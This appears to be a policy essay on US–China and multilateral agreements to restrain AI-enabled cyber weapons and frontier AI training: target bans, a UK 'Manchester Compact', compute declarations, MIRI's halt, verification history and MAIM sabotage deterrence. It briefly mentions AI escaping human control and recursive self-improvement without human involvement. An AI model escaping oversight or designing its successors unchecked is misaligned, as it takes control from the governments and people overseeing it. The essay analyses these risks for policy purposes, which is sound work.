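Rival states would need more than an incident channel to restrain a government that intends to attack. They would have to accept limits and find ways to make each other keep them. Proposals range from a promise not to attack hospitals to a worldwide halt in the development of stronger AI. The modest ones would not eliminate any cyber weapons, while the far-reaching ones would have states give up technology that their economies increasingly depend on. As of December 2026, China and the United States have accepted none of them.

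### Sparing hospitals, power grids and nuclear command

The simplest binding agreement would forbid attacks on a short list of targets. The existing UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure is similar, but it is voluntary and doesn't cover malware planted for later use. A treaty could define a violation separately for each target.

An agreement could forbid any cyber operation that disrupts hospital care. It would have to forbid any intrusion into nuclear command, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. A government that finds an intruder there can't tell a spy from a saboteur, and may have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike is coming. The ban on intrusions is probably the easiest rule to agree on, because both sides would gain from it so directly. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision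 to use nuclear weapons, though they did not mention intrusions.

Agreement on power grids is harder, because armies expect to attack them in a war. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for a conflict. *AI and Arms Control* argues that a total ban on military AI is infeasible but that states could ban particular uses. The precedents it cites are mixed. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, while limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities failed in wartime.

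The difference is probably how much military advantage states would have given up. A blinding laser does little that other weapons can't, whereas sinking merchant ships without warning could decide a war. The United States had accepted rules against it, but ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Disabling a hospital gains an army little, but a blackout can stop factories, railways and radar. A promise not to attack hospitals is therefore more likely to survive a war than a promise not to attack power grids.

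### What Britain and China have proposed

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes the G20 will adopt during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
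- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The Compact is mainly about AI escaping human control, and its outline does not mention attacks by governments. Outside checks and incident reports would still reveal dangerous cyber abilities sooner. AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

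Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting protects British companies from rules their foreign rivals don't face, but Britain is then asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet put into a dedicated law.

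China's proposals focus more on who gets the technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for testing based on risk and for human control of AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and one-sided restrictions on supply, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. Neither proposal limits what models can do or provides for inspectors. But they suggest that China would want chips and a larger role in writing the rules in exchange for accepting limits.

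### Keeping the weapons from everyone else

Rival states may find it easier to agree to keep AI-enabled cyber weapons from others than to limit their own. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and make non-proliferation one of the three parts of their plan. A pact between the leading AI states could bar developers from publishing or selling any model that passes an agreed test of cyberattack ability, and require them to guard its weights.

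Other states could easily check the part of this pact that bans publishing models. Developers publish models for people to download, so rivals would learn of a violation within hours. Rivals would not see a secret transfer to an ally or an undisclosed theft. The pact would also do nothing about the capable models that are already free to download. China would give up more than the United States because Chinese companies publish the strongest downloadable models.

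The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record than many people expected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members. None is known to have built one while still a member, though North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. But those states needed rare material and large plants, whereas a group that wants an AI-enabled cyber weapon may need only a model file and some rented chips.

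### Announcing a training run in advance

Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it begins. Developers and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if they didn't match. Each state could still train any model it liked, as long as it declared large runs and let the secretariat monitor them.

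Warning a rival that a very large run had started would help its cyber defence by giving it months to fix its own systems or ask for joint tests. Daley thinks both sides might want such warnings if each expects to go on developing AI, neither expects a small lead to last, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth.

The agreement loses its appeal for a state that expects to gain a permanent lead in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI could make a temporary lead last by helping to build its successors. If the US or Chinese government believes its own developers could secure such a lead, it has little reason to warn the other.

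### A halt to stronger AI

The most far-reaching proposal comes from MIRI, which wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until developers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think this could take decades. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban would cover models far below today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 and which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

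Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 16 chips could reach the thresholds in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

A small group outside the monitoring system could therefore train a minor model but not a banned one, unless training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 10^26 today in a little over four years. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and have inspectors interview the relatively few people able to do it. They call such restrictions "normally a bad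 idea" but see no way to make the halt last without them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts similar ideas into treaty language. It adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. States would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared sites. A new agency could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, if a majority of its council approved. The two versions differ on who would be in charge. The online draft gives the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, while the paper starts with only the United States and China.

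MIRI designed the halt to prevent superintelligence, and it would do less about cyber weapons. People could keep using existing models, including those that beat AISI's hardest test. If one such attack takes 84 chip-hours and a stolen model fits on 16 chips, an unmonitored group could run about 137 attacks a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use too, which would be more invasive. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to it.

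| Agreement | What it limits | How others would check | Who must join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain targets | Attacks on hospitals, power grids and nuclear command | Victims' logs and intelligence, after an attack | States with strong cyber forces | Useless if nobody can identify the attacker |
| Manchester Compact | No fixed limits yet; sets duties for developers | Independent experts | G20 members, above all China and the United States | Vague, and silent on attacks by governments |
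| Non-proliferation pact | Publication, sale and poor protection of dangerous models | Publication is visible; security audits | Every state with a leading developer | Capable models are already public |
| Advance declaration | Secret training above a compute threshold | Chip records and visits to suspect sites | China, the United States and countries that host their chips | Doesn't limit abilities or cover finished models |
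| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research on stronger AI | Chip monitoring, interviews, whistleblowers | Nearly every country | Existing models stay in use; no political support |

### What can middle powers do?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement would therefore soon need to include other countries, some of which already have leverage. The only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is in the Netherlands, and most of those chips are made in Taiwan.

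In June 2026 Chatham House described two choices for such middle powers. A country can align with one superpower, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to its models. But this doesn't guarantee access to the best model in a crisis, and hosting a superpower's data centres does little for a country's own cyber defence. Chatham House prefers the second choice, which is for middle powers to coordinate with each other. They could use the existing network of AI institutes to share warnings and send response teams across borders, and could bargain with AI companies as a bloc of customers. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private contacts between governments if official talks between Washington and Beijing stalled.

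Coordination among middle powers could make a ban on attacking certain targets more credible, because an accusation that ten governments have examined is harder to dismiss than one from Washington alone. It wouldn't give them a veto over what the superpowers build.

### Finding out who attacked

A ban on certain targets works only if the victim can name the attacker. Investigators usually start with the internet addresses the intruder connected from, but these often belong to rented servers or to other victims' hijacked machines. They then compare the intruder's tools, passwords and choice of targets with earlier cases. The best evidence often comes from intelligence agencies that were already watching the attacker's network or intercepting its messages. The government then has to decide whether to accuse anyone, since doing so may show the attacker how it was caught.

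Governments have taken from weeks to years to publicly blame another state for a cyberattack. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures after 25 days. Western governments took about two and a half months to blame Russia for disabling satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry, and almost eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. Governments may know who was responsible long before they say so publicly. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware built to look North Korean. Within about two weeks, newspapers reported that American intelligence suspected Russia, but the United States did not charge any Russian officers until October 2020.

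Intelligence agencies attach different degrees of confidence to the same evidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. An accused state can reject a judgement that rests on secret evidence, and a treaty body that never sees the evidence can't settle the dispute.

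Investigators have used coding habits, language mistakes and working hours to identify groups, and an AI agent that writes fresh code around the clock could leave fewer of these clues. But attackers who use a company's hosted model leave records with that company, which is how Anthropic could trace the 2025 espionage campaign. Nobody keeps such records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

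It can also be unclear whether an attack involved AI. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested AI tools, but investigations were continuing. If a treaty banned only AI-run attacks on hospitals, an accused state could argue that AI had not run the attack, so it would be better to ban attacks on hospitals by any means.

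### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that a state gains 10 if it cheats on an agreement unnoticed and loses 5 if others catch it, compared with complying. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating is a bad bet when

10(1 − p) − 5p < 0, so p > 10/15 ≈ 67 percent

The chance of detection must therefore exceed two thirds. "Detection" here includes every step needed before the state is penalized. If there is a 90 percent chance that the victim notices an attack, an 80 percent chance that it identifies the attacker and a 90 percent chance that other states accept the evidence and act, the combined chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 percent. This is just below two thirds, so the state can still expect to gain slightly from cheating, even though each step is likely to succeed.

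The required chance of detection also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. If it expected a secret model to give it a lasting military lead worth 100, with the same penalty of 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 95 percent. Raising the penalty helps, but only if the threat is believable. Few countries could afford to cut off trade with China or the United States for long.

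So far, the sum assumes that a state that gets caught loses whatever it gained. That is roughly true of a half-built missile base, but not of a model. Once training has finished, the state can copy the weights to places inspectors don't know about, then apologise and even hand over the original. If it keeps a value of K, getting caught costs it only 5 − K, and the condition becomes

p > 10 ÷ (15 − K)

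| Value the cheater keeps after getting caught (K) | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 67% |
| 3 | More than 83% |
| 5 | Even certain detection only makes cheating break even |
| 8 | Impossible; the cheater gains 3 even if caught |

With K at 8 and a 90 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to rise from 5 to more than 9.1 to remove the incentive to cheat. Daley therefore argues that detection after copying informs governments too late to serve as a warning. Daley wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as extra inspections followed by loss of market access.

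Inspectors have more chances to detect a secret training run the longer it lasts. If their chance of noticing it is the same each week, they need only about a 6 percent chance per week to have a two-thirds chance of detecting a 116-day run. A state with four times as many chips could finish in 29 days, so inspectors would need about 23 percent per week, although that many chips would be easier to spot. Exploits are the worst case for inspectors, because an AI agent may find one in hours and the state can copy it immediately.

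These numbers are invented, and governments don't calculate this precisely. A state may also cheat because it expects its rival to. Baker points out that weak verification makes this worse by giving each side more reason to cheat first.

### Three inspections or seven?

A government can't calculate how much undetected cheating it should accept. In 1963, Washington and Moscow disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Washington had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections, and Moscow regarded inspectors as likely spies.

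Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which ones to inspect at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If a country needed five tests to develop a useful new weapon, three inspections would have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 92 percent chance. Whether seven inspections were enough therefore depended on whether a single undetected test would matter, which is a question about military danger and trust.

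In the debate over banning nuclear tests, each side could find technical support for the answer it preferred. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. The negotiators settled for a partial ban that did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement would invite the same tactics, because someone can always describe a way to hide a training run and present it as proof that verification is hopeless.

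Joint technical work can narrow such arguments before negotiators take fixed positions. In 1976 governments at the Geneva disarmament talks set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. Over two decades the group developed ways to exchange and analyse seismic data and tested them in international exercises. Negotiators of the 1996 test ban treaty based its monitoring system on that work. The system's sensors are operating even though the treaty has not entered into force.

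Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. Developers, chip makers and independent scientists could test what a monitoring device detects, how fast it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. A panel that both sides trusted could publish the conclusions without revealing how to evade monitoring. China and the United States could start this work without first agreeing to any limits.

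### What nuclear inspectors missed

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans, but few states had seriously tried to cheat them. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. International inspectors at first focused on the nuclear sites that states declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments strengthened the system with agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

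Even the stronger system depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, because inspectors have no reliable way to find secret sites themselves. An AI treaty would probably depend on such tips too, which would give countries with large spy services more influence over whom inspectors investigate.

Detection does not guarantee enforcement. Early inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted, which set off years of diplomacy, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Baker nevertheless draws a fairly hopeful lesson for rules on large-scale training. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so governments could start with incomplete monitoring of chips and give inspectors powers that could be expanded later.

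### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a way to restrain a rival without its consent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, so rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with secret interference in a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. They argue that states expecting this response would not try to race ahead.

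Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer whose training run keeps failing loses the run whether or not it knows who is responsible. They regard AI designing its own successors without human involvement as a clear trigger for sabotage. They also think the threat of sabotage would lead to treaties, because states that can sabotage each other have a reason to accept inspections that would show that an attack is unnecessary.

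The RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or know exactly when to strike. That uncertainty would make each almost paranoid about the other. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up in AI development, and make their infrastructure resilient enough that a sudden breakthrough couldn't defeat them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that agreed warnings and steps of escalation would reduce them.

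The objection about intelligence is the more serious one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's advance in January 2025 surprised American officials, partly because it came more from better methods than from additional chips. A state might miss a breakthrough like that, or attack a data centre that was only serving ordinary customers. Such mistakes happen with simpler targets. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it made weapons.

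*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another problem. If developers make their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival government could threaten those projects only with missiles, and would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. But developers have to improve security anyway to keep criminals from stealing their models.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has limits, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a simple model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize exceeds

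V* = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of trying. With π at one half and I at 1, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the required prize from 102 to 1,002, so a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent. In the model's race to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the board, D cancels out. A state that holds back would suffer from its rival's disaster anyway, so fear of disaster doesn't slow either of them. MAIM tries to supply the missing deterrent by threatening an attack before the race is over.

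MAIM would make it harder to agree limits on cyber weapons. A state that relied on sabotage would need cyber weapons good enough to get into the best-defended data centres in the world, and would refuse any treaty that limited them. MIRI's approach partly shares this problem, because *If Anyone Builds It* would let members use cyberattacks or military force, as a last resort, against a state that broke the halt. Neither plan offers much against a finished model, because destroying the data centre where it was trained leaves copies elsewhere intact.

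### Are limits realistic at all?

James Lewis, the historian of the UN cyber talks, thinks calls for AI agreements are premature. Writing mainly about AI and biological weapons for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he argues that rivals must first share a sense of danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that the danger needs a joint response. He says China worries about AI weapons but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. He adds that China might join talks mainly to slow the United States, since in earlier arms talks it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

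Lewis also doubts that anyone could write the rules. Exporters of missile technology can use range and payload as thresholds, but nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that will last. Each additional participant makes agreement harder, so Lewis would not begin at the UN. These objections count more against the halt than against the other proposals, because a halt needs lasting thresholds and the participation of nearly every country.

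The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), is more hopeful about talks on military AI. It argues that the United States and China both want strategic stability and want to avoid unintended escalation, and that their interests are this close on few other AI topics. Rivals can share these aims without trusting each other. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel gives this view some support, though a government can want to hear about accidents and still be unwilling to give up weapons.

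Rival states therefore have the most common ground on rules against entering nuclear command systems and on notices of large training runs, neither of which needs a durable measure of what a model can do. Lewis would rather strengthen existing treaties than write a new one for AI. Governments can start from the 1972 convention for biological weapons, but no existing treaty limits possession of cyber weapons.
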